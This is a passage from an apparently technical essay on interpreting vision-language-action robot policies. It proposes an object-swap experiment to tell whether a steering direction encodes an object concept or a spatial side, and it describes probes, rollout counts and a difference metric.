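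Both explanations therefore remain plausible for steered object choice. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller adds the same vector to image and instruction tokens, so it could act through either route. Swann and colleagues likewise found both general and memorised features in VLAs using sparse autoencoders. One result that favours the concept explanation is that value vectors also made the robot choose glass more often in the oven task. These vectors come from the model's weights, so they can't encode where the glass bowl stood in the trials.

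### Swapping the objects after fitting the probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues report no trial in which the objects changed places between fitting and steering. Such a trial would be cheap, since it needs no new probe:

1. Fit the probe with the banana on the left and the fork on the right, then fix its weights, layer and target range.
2. Swap the two objects.
3. Alternate between unsteered rollouts, rollouts steered towards the banana and rollouts steered towards the fork, with 50 of each.
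4. Record which object the gripper first closes on, and where.

The steered arm should now go right if the direction selects the banana, or go left and take the fork if it selects a side. The clearest measure is the share of rollouts that take the banana when steered towards the banana, minus the share that take it when steered towards the fork. A difference near 100 percentage points would mean the direction selects an object, and one near −100 would mean it selects a side. A difference near zero could mean the direction has no effect in the new layout, or that it contains both kinds of information, which cancel, as they would with the weights (0.5, 0.5).

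After a swap, each object is in the other's old place, so the arm could reach the banana by going to a familiar spot. One further set of rollouts should put both objects where neither stood before, and another should put a different object, such as a lemon, in the banana's old place. The equivalent test for the coffee mug is to turn it so its handle points the other way.

Researchers could also vary the layout while collecting the probe's data. If the banana is on the left in half of the rollouts, and the robot reaches left equally often in both layouts, neither the layout nor the side of the reach predicts the choice of object by itself. The two together do, but a linear probe can't compute the choice from them, just as it couldn't read the product x₁x₂ in the earlier toy model. A probe that still predicted the choice in new rollouts would have to read something the network had already computed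 about the object itself. Researchers would still need steering to show that the policy uses it.
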